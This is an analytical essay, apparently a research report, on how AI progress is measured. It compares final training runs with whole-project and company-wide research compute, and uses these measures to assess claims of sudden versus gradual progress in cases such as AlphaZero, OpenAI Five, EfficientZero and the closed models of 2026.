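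The most extreme example in the same survey is Gemma-SEA-LION-9B-IT, a version of Google's Gemma model adapted to Southeast Asian languages. Its developers used eight chips for about a week, or 1,350 GPU-hours, which comes to $2,700 at $2 an hour. That understates the cost of a capable language model because Google had already paid for nearly all of the training. The R1 figure has the same problem, but it is easier to miss because DeepSeek paid for both the earlier training and the final run.

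Tuning adds to the compute used even when the developer already has a recipe. The team that trained Olmo 3, an open language model, tested four learning rates for one late stage of training in four parallel runs, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The runs used about 37,000 GPU-hours, three quarters of them on settings the team rejected. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that a single dollar figure gives a poor picture of the resources needed, and reports the elapsed time as well. Training the 32-billion-weight model would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The paper notes that this mostly reflects applying the team's best recipe, and that substantial new research ideas could have made the timeline much longer.

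### How much computing goes to final runs

Cottier and colleagues estimated that a project's total compute is between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. They based this on a few cases:

- OpenAI trained several smaller versions of GPT-3, which added about 14% to the compute of the main run. The true ratio is almost certainly higher, because this leaves out failed runs and other experiments.
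- The final run for BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, used 37% of the project's energy, which implies a ratio of 2.7.
- The Meta team that trained OPT-175B put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- An estimate for all of Meta's AI work gave one unit of experimentation for every two units of training.

The upper limit of four is a judgement about how many large experiments a developer might need before the final run.

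Denain and Wu found much higher ratios by looking at whole companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared that spending with estimates of the cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later.

| Project or company | Final runs as a share of the total | Total includes | Main uncertainty |
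|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | At most 88% | Smaller versions of the model | Omits failed runs and other experiments |
| OPT-175B | About 50% | The project | The developers' own rough figure |
| BLOOM | 37% | The project's energy use | Energy stands in for compute |
| Typical large project, according to Cottier and colleagues | 45% (25% to 83%) | All runs and experiments | Few cases, all from 2022 or earlier |
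| MiniMax | 22.6% | $141 million of research computing over a year | The cost of one video model |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $216 million of research computing over a year | Omits computing on its own machines |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | $5 billion of research computing over a year | Press reports of projections shown to investors |

The project and company figures differ mainly because a project's total covers only one model and the experiments that led to it, while a company's total also includes models it never released, basic research, and the making of synthetic training data. The projects are also older, and developers may now do more experiments for each released model.

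The company figures are also in dollars, not FLOP. Experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does, because jobs fail and machines sit idle while people decide what to try next. If research workloads achieved half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

Each company's figure has its own weaknesses. The OpenAI estimate starts from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, its research and training came to $6 billion, and the final runs' share falls to about 8%.

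Epoch AI also had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives about $390 million, which is most of the roughly $500 million spent on final runs. Even if all three inputs were at the top of their ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

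The share of MiniMax's research computing that went to final runs depends heavily on Hailuo 02, its video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%, with a plausible range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for its other models, because some of the research spending was for Hailuo. Z.ai's share of 12.3% counts only computing the company bought from others, so any research on its own machines would lower it.

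Anthropic, the developer of Claude, filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares in the United States. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows how its computing is split between customers and research, but gives no share for final runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion. Training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models took at least $5.93 billion, about five times the minimum of $1.20 billion reported for a year earlier. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest final runs grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2023. One company's spending over one year can't establish a trend, but research spending may be growing faster than the cost of final runs.

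The compute used for a final training run can fall while total spending on compute rises, as happened with GPT-5. OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total computing budget grew from about $7 billion in 2024, including the cost of serving users, to about $17 billion in 2025, based on Epoch AI's statement that the $50 billion committed for 2026 is roughly triple the previous year's spending. Someone who looked only at final runs would see a better model trained with less compute and might credit the whole gain to software, overlooking the compute used in experiments to develop that software.

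For V3, a project ratio of 1.2 to 4 would put the cost of the whole project's computing at between $7 million and $22 million. The company shares, from 9.6% to 22.6%, would put it at between $25 million and $58 million. Nobody knows whether DeepSeek's mix of work resembled that of any of these companies, so these figures only show how much the estimate depends on the choice of ratio.

### OpenAI Five's retraining run

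Developers rarely repeat a finished project from scratch, so it's usually impossible to measure how much the path to a result added to the resources it took. OpenAI did repeat one project, its Dota 2 system OpenAI Five. The original system trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 and beat the world champions shortly before training ended. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it used 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The system trained for 180 days of those ten months because the team often restarted it or went back to an earlier version.

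During those months the publisher, Valve, released new versions of Dota 2, and the team added actions and altered the network. Training a new network after every change would have cost too much. The team instead used a method it called surgery, which converts the old network into one that fits the new setup and plays equally well. It did this more than twenty times. The team last switched to a new version of the game eight days before the match with the champions.

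After the match, the team trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch, using only the final version of the game, the network and the settings. Rerun used 150 petaFLOP-per-second-days, about a fifth as much as OpenAI Five, and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped it. Rerun must have matched OpenAI Five's strength before it could beat it so often, so a fifth overestimates the compute needed to repeat the result.

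Berner and colleagues wrote that Rerun took two months, but the dates they give, 18 May to 12 June 2019, span less than four weeks. This discrepancy doesn't affect the compute figures.

The team could not have saved the other four fifths by starting with Rerun. The settings that made Rerun cheap came out of the ten-month run, and so did the final version of the code. If the environment had been ready and well understood from the start, Berner and colleagues saw little need for surgery. They also estimated how much worse the path could have been. Twenty runs of two months each would have taken 40 months, and at Rerun's size they would have used about four times the compute of OpenAI Five. (The team would probably have made fewer changes in that case.)

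The 770 figure probably doesn't cover the entire project either. It describes one long run, and the team also ran separate, smaller experiments, such as week-long tests of different batch sizes at an eighth of Rerun's scale. The figure doesn't include the staff or the one-against-one Dota bot that OpenAI showed at a tournament in 2017.

### What AlphaZero inherited

AlphaZero's four-hour run is more like Rerun than OpenAI Five, because DeepMind already knew that the method worked. AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players after learning from human games and then from self-play, and AlphaGo Zero had learned from self-play alone. AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's procedure to chess and shogi.

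Those earlier systems used much more compute than the 20,000 chip-hours that took AlphaZero past Stockfish. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used about 115,000 chip-hours, if each of some 1,600 machines needed only one chip. On the same assumption, its 40-day run, which Dan Huang priced at $35 million, used about 1.3 million.

The compute total for AlphaZero's chess depends on which earlier runs are counted. If only AlphaGo Zero's three-day run was necessary to learn that the method worked, the total is about 135,000 chip-hours, or seven times the four-hour figure. Adding the 40-day run raises it to about 74 times. Neither total includes the original AlphaGo or any of DeepMind's smaller experiments. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than AlphaZero's chess run, whereas GPT-4's predecessor added little to its total because training compute had grown so much in between.

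There is also no correct way to divide the shared compute. The AlphaGo Zero runs contributed to AlphaZero's play in chess, shogi and Go. Counting all of their compute toward chess is fair if chess is the only result of interest. But someone who did the same for each game and added the three totals would count the same runs three times.

### How the choice changes the length of a gain

How long a gain took, like how much it cost, depends on whether one counts only the final run, the whole project or the longer programme.

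| Gain | Final run | Whole project or programme |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero passes Stockfish | 4 hours | 26 months from AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui to the AlphaZero preprint |
| OpenAI's Dota 2 system reaches world-champion level | About 2 months (Rerun) | 10 months for OpenAI Five, and about 20 months from the 2017 tournament to the win over the champions |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 54 days | At least 11 months from DeepSeek's paper on its mixture-of-experts design |

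The longer periods depend on where one starts to count. They are minimum figures, because work on AlphaGo began before its match against Fan Hui and DeepSeek had trained language models before 2024.

A forecaster who uses only the length of the final run for a new problem is assuming that the method already fits it. That was true for shogi, where AlphaZero passed the leading program in two hours with the procedure it had used for chess. But Dota 2 has hidden information, thousands of possible actions at each moment and matches of around 45 minutes, and OpenAI had to spend months adapting its methods to the game before the two-month run was possible.

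### Which total to use

To copy a known result, a company that has the published method needs the final run, some tuning and access to enough chips. Rerun suggests that, at least in one case, this took less than a fifth of the compute used in the original training. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, since they can skip experiments that others have already done. They can read the leaders' papers or train on the output of the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training, and MiniMax spent 22.6% of its compute on final runs, a larger share than OpenAI. Z.ai also follows the leaders, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Data from three companies, each with a wide margin of error, isn't enough to tell whether the pattern is real.

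Someone copying a model may still have to buy the hardware, which for a model like GPT-4 cost 20 times as much as the final run. Renting avoids this only if a cloud company has thousands of chips free at once. The cost of copying a model also falls quickly as methods and chips improve, so the cost of copying GPT-4 in 2025 is a poor guide to the cost in 2023.

A developer that wants to reach a level nobody has reached needs to budget for the whole project, including failed runs and staff. For every dollar spent on a final run, the companies above spent roughly $3.40 to $9.40 on other research computing, and staff costs were additional. Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's own projections to estimate its 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research computing and about $2.7 billion for serving customers. That leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

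Even these totals cover only companies that succeeded. They leave out attempts that ended without a result, so a developer planning a first attempt should expect to spend more than the average successful company.

Comparing a field's progress with calendar time requires the widest total, which covers every team, including those that failed, and the years of work they built on. This total is also the hardest to calculate, because many developers disclose neither their compute nor their budgets, and a careless sum would count shared research again for every model that used it. Adding up each company's yearly research spending avoids the double counting, because a company pays for each experiment only once, however many models benefit from it.

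## Which claims about sudden or gradual progress came from mixing the measures?

Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner level to beating the top-ranked player. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours of training to go from random moves to passing the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. People tend to cite the training time when they expect AI to overtake humans suddenly, and the calendar time when they expect a gradual change. Both figures are accurate, but people often use them to answer questions that need a different measure.

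### A jump measured in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the earlier trend a result arrived. In its example, a technology stands at 600 units and improves by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

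The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and 20 of the 38 trends they examined had at least one jump of ten years or more. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The best chess program's rating on the Swedish list had no jump of ten years between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a smaller one in 2007, of a little over five years. (A jump on that list can come from testers switching to faster computers as well as from a better program.)

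The size of a jump depends on how the researcher extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern*, a huge civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises.

Whether a jump in compute counts as sudden also depends on how fast the field was already moving. If a company trains a system with 10,000 times as much compute as the previous record, in a field where the record grows tenfold a year, the jump equals four years of progress and falls short of the ten-year threshold. In computer chess, where hardware grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, the same jump equals 29 years of progress and passes the threshold.

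### The same jump on three axes

AI Impacts plots progress against years. The same result can look quite different when plotted against compute or spending. Imagine a game in which ten times as much compute adds 500 Elo points. Programmers spend the same amount every year, and chips double in speed every two years, so programs gain about 75 points a year. Then a large company spends 100 times as much as anyone before and uses special chips that do ten times as much arithmetic per dollar. Its program beats the record set a year earlier by 1,500 points.

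| Horizontal axis | What changed | Gain the old trend predicts | Verdict on a gain of 1,500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | One year passed | 75 points | 19 years early |
| Spending | 100 times as much money | 1,000 points | Ahead of trend, by as much as another tenfold rise in spending would add |
| Compute | 1,000 times as much arithmetic | 1,500 points | On trend |

The relevant figure for people who play this game is 19 years, because they lost that much warning. The relevant measure for a researcher who wants to know whether the company discovered a better method is compute, which fully accounts for the progress.

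GPT-3 is a real example of this. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion in February 2020, and GPT-3 had 175 billion about four months later. The largest models had grown about 11-fold in the previous year, so GPT-3's tenfold increase was almost a year of growth at that rate and came about eight months early. But its prediction error was roughly what the trend among smaller models implied for a model of its size. Some particular skill, such as writing code, could still have jumped, because prediction error can fall steadily even when one skill improves suddenly.

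Whether progress looks sudden also depends on which ability is measured. AI Impacts discusses the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to learn several games with a single system. It answers that such a jump would mean little if nobody had been trying to improve on that measure, but it had not investigated whether anyone had.

### Chess in four hours

Press coverage of AlphaZero in 2017 compared one training run with the whole history of chess. In *Google's AI has mastered all the chess knowledge in history*, on the World Economic Forum's website, Dockrill wrote that the program had absorbed and surpassed "all of humanity's chess knowledge" in about the time it takes to drive from New York to Washington.

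Some of the errors are small. Dockrill wrote that AlphaZero took four hours "to learn the rules", although he also wrote, correctly, that its programmers gave it the rules. He linked the four hours to the 100-game match against Stockfish, but the network that won 28 of those games had trained for nine hours.

The bigger problem is that he didn't mention the 5,000 chips. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work, which would have made a less exciting headline. The four hours was also the time one machine took to overtake another.

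Readers naturally took the four hours as a sign of what might happen elsewhere. Dockrill quoted David Kramaley, who runs a chess-training website, as saying that the algorithm "could run cities, continents, universes". But how soon a program could run a city depends on how long developers would take to build a good simulation of one and adapt the method to it. In chess, both steps were done before the four hours began, because the rules of the game are a perfect simulator and DeepMind had already spent more than two years on AlphaGo and its successors.

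### Three days against centuries

Yudkowsky had made a more careful argument about AlphaGo Zero two months earlier. In 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson had debated "foom", the idea that a single AI system could improve fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the new program supported his side, because it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. He also cited its simple design, its development by a single laboratory and its very fast improvement.

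The post opens with a sentence saying that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs" and became superhuman after three days of self-play. The finished program used those four TPUs to play its matches. Four TPUs running for three days would provide 288 chip-hours, while the self-play games probably took about 115,000, or 400 times as many. On four TPUs, those games would have taken more than three years.

Yudkowsky didn't claim that four chips did the training, and he named Google's TPUs as one possible reason nobody else could build the program. But a reader who sees the two figures side by side will probably combine them.

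He also wrote that "humans take centuries to do 3 days of AI learning". Over those centuries of calendar time, each generation of players had to learn the game from scratch. In the three days of clock time, about 1,600 machines played at once, and all their games trained one network. To compare them in the same unit, one person playing one-hour games for eight hours a day would need about 1,700 years to play AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, and one chip would need about 13 years. The machine is still about 130 times faster, but that is a much smaller gap than the one between centuries and three days.

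Yudkowsky's best evidence doesn't depend on hardware. He pointed out that in two years Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that people hardly bothered to compete. This claim uses only calendar time, and two years is about right for games without a handicap, since AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017.

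His explanation for the two years is weaker. He wrote that this is "just" what happens when developers improve and simplify the architecture. The simpler design did help, since AlphaGo Zero beat its predecessors without learning from any human games. But DeepMind also had far more staff and machines than the people who wrote earlier Go programs, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the progress came from the better method and how much from the much bigger budget.

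### Hanson's reply

Hanson didn't dispute the three days, and he agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's. He asked how fast one system's abilities could grow relative to the rest of the world's, across a range of tasks as broad as the economy.

Hanson argued that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or using linear regression to make predictions from data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected any AI with broad abilities to be complicated too. He therefore considered one more simple tool weak evidence for either side. When a reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was at least some evidence for Yudkowsky, because its developers had removed complicated parts and made it stronger, Hanson answered that he counted it as the difference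 between having N and N + 1 simple tools.

He was right that the speed of learning one game doesn't measure breadth. But he also wrote that AI progress had been slow when averaged over all fields, and that at past rates it might take centuries to reach human level. That estimate is in calendar time and reflects past budgets. Since then, the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so past rates were a poor guide even if he measured them correctly.

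Language models have also weakened his expectation that breadth requires many separate parts, since one training run can now produce a system with some skill at law exams, mathematics and programming. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it applied equally well to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple design and a great deal of compute to beat more specialised systems. A year later, he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else, which is a substantial lead for one company but very different from one system outgrowing the world.

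### A slightly weaker system first

Another argument for sudden progress is that a network has no skill when training begins and may be far better than people when it ends. A developer could therefore go from a useless system to a vastly superhuman one in a few days.

Christiano answered this in a 2018 essay on the speed of AI progress, arguing that before anyone can train an extremely powerful system, someone else can train a slightly worse one. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for somebody to spend half as much on a weaker AI that could transform the world, because they would have made enormous profits for those six months.

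Outsiders already have the best systems from earlier runs, so the change they experience is the gap between those systems and the new one, which the within-run curve doesn't measure. In Jones's Hex experiments, a player with half its opponent's training compute still won about a third of the games.

AI Impacts gives a similar answer to a related argument, that a developer who finds the right AI design could quickly train it and run vast numbers of copies. Searching for a good design probably takes much more compute than training one system, which takes much more than running it, so the developer would have enough machines for both. AI Impacts replies that those copies would replace software that was only somewhat worse, unless the design itself was a large jump.

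Progress could still be fast. Christiano expected a gap of years between very powerful AI, which he associated with economic growth of 50% or so, and incredibly powerful AI, which might bring 100%. But *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out that the gap doesn't have to last years for progress to count as continuous. If every step took a week, each system could be slightly better than the last and the whole crossing could still take only months.

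Christiano's argument also has a condition. Somebody must already be spending about half as much on the same approach.

### Testing the argument on Go

In 2015, nobody else had a Go program close to AlphaGo's strength. DeepMind rated the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol about 1,840 Elo points above Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs. By the standard Elo formula, Crazy Stone would win about one game in 40,000 against it.

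When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Go in 2021, Christiano said that jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individuals and spends more on it. He expected companies to be spending too much on advanced AI for a similar jump to happen there. He also thought AlphaGo's jump amounted to only a few years of progress.

As a rough check, his other estimates put the AlphaGo of October 2015 one or two years early, because at one stone a year it had made four or five years of progress in the little over three years since 2012. By the match against Lee Sedol, the program was probably 5 to 7 stones ahead of 2012, or one to three years early. Neither lead is close to AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. This assumes that stones are equal steps, which Yudkowsky rejected. Measured against spending instead of time, the jump would be smaller still, by an amount that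 depends on how far DeepMind outspent the earlier programmers.

Yudkowsky accepted that the money might explain Go, but doubted that money would always go to the right approach. The first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor were unusual prototypes at the edge of much larger fields, where most of the spending had gone elsewhere. Similarly, someone might spend a billion dollars on the approach that leads to very powerful AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. Christiano replied that the more valuable an application is, the more speculative investment it attracts.

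Spending since then has supported Christiano's view of the total. He put spending on AI research in 2021 at about $10 billion a year, and OpenAI alone committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, though some of that pays for serving users. The largest training budget can therefore no longer jump a thousandfold as it could for Go. But we can't infer from high total spending whether the next important idea will come from the well-funded part of the field.

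### The dispute over EfficientZero

In November 2021, Yudkowsky proposed EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from two hours of play, as a possible counterexample. A different team had apparently made a huge improvement on DeepMind's MuZero.

The size of EfficientZero's improvement over MuZero depended on the frame counts and scores being compared. Yudkowsky cited 100,000 frames for EfficientZero and 200 million for MuZero, a ratio of 2,000. The test allows 400,000 frames, so the correct ratio is 500. MuZero had also reached higher scores by playing more, as Yudkowsky suspected, so the ratio wasn't between equal levels of skill.

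Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, compared scores instead. EfficientZero's mean and median scores were 2.7 and 2.8 times those of the best earlier program. Yudkowsky objected that a ratio of scores doesn't show how far ahead a program is. He wanted to know how much more play the earlier program would need to catch up, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural measure. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, estimated that the most sample-efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much play. Christiano thought the true figure was probably higher.

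Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, an average of 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, if EfficientZero was a fourfold improvement in one year, it made 1.3 years of progress and came about four months early. If it was a tenfold improvement, it came about 14 months early. These estimates rest on guesses for only two earlier years, but no plausible figure would make EfficientZero a jump of decades.

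Later scores suggest that 2021 was an unusual year. EfficientZero raised the best median from about 0.39 to 1.09 that year, and three years later EfficientZero V2 raised it only to 1.29. Christiano said he would be more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard to learn from so little play and failed. But he thought few people had worked on the problem, and that it was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. Yudkowsky thought this only showed that a neglected research area could produce a large advance.

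The amount of practice a program needs is also a different measure from the compute it uses. Christiano expected that adding MuZero's kind of search to the best earlier program would reduce the play it needed but increase the compute. The same advance could therefore be a large improvement when measured by practice and a step backwards when measured by compute.

### Do AlphaZero's days predict fast learning elsewhere?

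In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky extended the self-play example to general AI. He wrote that early humans couldn't play superhuman Go after hearing the rules and practising for a day, but that a developer could give an early general AI that ability.

Critics of such forecasts have usually cited calendar time. One objected that in most fields, machines have taken years, sometimes decades, to go from doing a task at all to vastly outperforming people. Another wrote that AI hadn't passed through the human IQ range in three minutes and would take 5 to 20 years to do so. These objections don't rule out fast learning, because a single training run can cross the human range in a few hours even when the field took decades to cross it, as happened in Go.

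Whether a system can learn a new skill in days depends mainly on how quickly it can practise. At a human pace of an hour a game, AlphaZero's four hours of training would have taken more than five months with 5,000 copies of the program playing day and night, and 43 years with 50 copies.

Programming is closer to chess, because a computer can run a model's code and check the answer. In the latest MLPerf tests, chips took minutes to train a model on coding tasks, though only to a fixed target. Running a factory or treating patients is closer to the case with 50 copies, unless someone builds an accurate simulator.

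### Fifty years of chess as a forecast

People have also used calendar time to predict slow progress. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, once accepted Yudkowsky's view that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is vast and the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny. On that view, an AI that took ten years to cross the first gap might cross the second in a day.

Grace's work changed his mind. In his 2017 essay, he noted that chess programs had taken about fifty years to go from the worst human players to the best, and that other fields looked similar. He considered several explanations. Human brains might not be built for chess, so that weak players use very little of their brains' power while the best players use a significant part of it. Machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Or the human range might really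 be immense. If so, he wrote, steady progress would take a long time to cross it in areas such as common sense and scientific planning, as it had in chess. (He also worried that if evolution had produced such a wide range so quickly, intelligence might be easy to scale up.)

How large the step from chimpanzee to human brains looks depends on the scale. Alexander used the encephalisation quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. By subtraction, the step from chimpanzee to human is two and a half times as large as the step from mouse to chimpanzee. By division, it is smaller, a factor of three against a factor of five, and neither method gives a number of years.

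The compute that chess programs needed to cross the human range is a better guide for forecasters than the fifty years they took. The range from 800 to 2882 Elo was between 6.3 and 10.4 OOMs wide, depending on how much Elo each increase in speed was worth. If effective compute grew at Greenblatt's figure for recent AI, about 1.2 OOMs a year, crossing a range that wide would take between five and nine years. This estimate treats the compute that chess programs used during play as training compute, and nobody has measured the width of the human range in common sense. But the fifty years come from a field whose computers improved slowly, and there is no reason to expect the same number in other fields.

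### Thousands of years of practice

AlphaZero can seem like a very slow learner because it needed the equivalent of 2,400 years of chess to match the best human, though that practice took an hour and a half. The practice total is a fair criticism of how efficiently it learned from each game, but it is little help in predicting when programs will overtake people.

Even as a measure of efficiency, the number of games played gives different results depending on whose games are counted. A reader of Yudkowsky's post assumed that a serious Go player plays two games a day for 60 years, or about 44,000 games, and that 120 million people have ever played Go. That comes to about 5 trillion games, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero played, so the reader concluded that the program was about a million times more efficient than human civilisation. But AlphaGo Zero needed about 110 times as many games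 as a single serious player plays in those 60 years.

Other readers doubted that counting games was sensible. One who knew Go thought a person doesn't learn much more from playing ten games in four hours than from playing one, and pointed out that serious players also solve problems and discuss games. A fair comparison with all of humanity would also have to account for the many people who learned the same things separately.

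The table gives a corrected version of each claim.

| Claim | Measure used | Measure needed | Corrected claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero mastered all chess knowledge in four hours | Training time | Compute, and development time | Given the rules and a method that DeepMind had already developed, 5,000 chips took four hours to train a program that passed Stockfish, which no human could beat |
| People need centuries for three days of AI learning | Calendar time against training time | Practice and compute | AlphaGo Zero played about 1,700 years' worth of games, using about 13 chip-years |
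| Go programs became far better than professionals in two years | Calendar time | Calendar time | True from the first win over a professional; the crossing from strong amateur took about five years |
| At past rates, human-level AI might take centuries | Calendar time at past budgets | Growth in compute, and the range of tasks | Past rates predict the future only if budgets and methods improve at the old pace |
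| AI will go from useless to overwhelming within one run | Within-run curve | Frontier curve | The new system will be a small step beyond earlier ones if others have spent nearly as much on the same approach |
| EfficientZero needed 2,000 times less play than MuZero | Practice at different scores | Practice at equal scores | It needed perhaps four times less, or somewhat better than that |
| Chess took fifty years, so other fields will be slow | Calendar time | Width of the range, and growth in compute | A range as wide as that of chess would take five to nine years at recent growth rates |
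| A program that needs thousands of years of practice is no threat to human experts | Human-equivalent experience | Training time where simulation is cheap, and practice time where it isn't | The total matters only if the system has to practise at the speed of the real world |

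## What can outsiders measure when developers do not publish their compute?

DeepMind published the number of chips and hours used to train AlphaZero, so anyone can calculate its training compute in chip-years. OpenAI has published the approximate number of chips for its 2026 flagship model but not the hours. For such models, outsiders have to estimate compute from partial information or use release dates and test scores instead.

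### Counting operations, or counting chips

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. The first counts operations. A language model uses each of its weights about once per token, and each use takes one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to six:

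compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on just over 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10^25. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the weights the model uses for each token.

The second method multiplies the number of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts utilisation at 30% to 50% for typical large runs. Epoch AI prefers the first method because it doesn't require guessing utilisation.

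When a developer publishes too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes works backwards from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models of known compute, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. These estimates also can't be used to measure how much skill a given amount of compute produces, because they already assume a relationship between compute and test scores. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave them out of such studies.

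### Two estimates for GPT-4.5

OpenAI didn't publish the compute for GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. Epoch AI used satellite images of a data centre, among other evidence, to estimate the number of Nvidia H100 chips and the length of the run. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the second method gives these limits:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
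| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% |
| Compute | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |

The high figure is nearly eight times the low one, and taking the middle of each range gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, an estimate apparently based on test scores. That is about a fifth of the middle figure and below the low one. If utilisation were 15%, the low figure would fall to about 5 × 10^25, and the list's estimate would be within the range. Epoch AI was more confident in its evidence about the chips and the duration than in any FLOP figure.

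Epoch AI labels its estimates by how far off they might be. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of three of the truth, a "likely" one within ten and a "speculative" one within 31, each with 90% probability. A speculative estimate's range therefore spans three orders of magnitude. Estimates of the gap between the median and the best of two million professionals run from 0.8 to 5 orders of magnitude, so a speculative estimate can't show how much of the gap a new model crossed.

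### The closed models of 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It told reporters that the model's training run was its largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declined in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* to discuss the model's size or design. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted or how many tokens it trained the model on.

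Even the chip count was reported inconsistently. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI trained Astra on "~100K+" of a system that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) refers to GPUs in its headline and server racks in its text. Huang must have meant GPUs, because 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, each faster than an H100, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025 equalled 1.7 million H100s.

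The estimate of Astra's compute depends heavily on the length of the run, which is unknown. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At 30% to 50% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform between 6 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP a day. If Astra's run was as long as Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, it used between 6 × 10^26 and 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. A one-month run might have used only 2 × 10^26, less than the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's statement makes such a short run unlikely, unless "largest" referred only to the number of chips.

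As of September 2026, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the usual fivefold growth a year, the record should have grown more than sixfold in those 14 months. Either growth slowed or developers have not disclosed enough about larger runs for Epoch AI to estimate them. The Grok 4 figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI scaled it up from what was known about Grok 3, relying on statements from xAI that were often vague.

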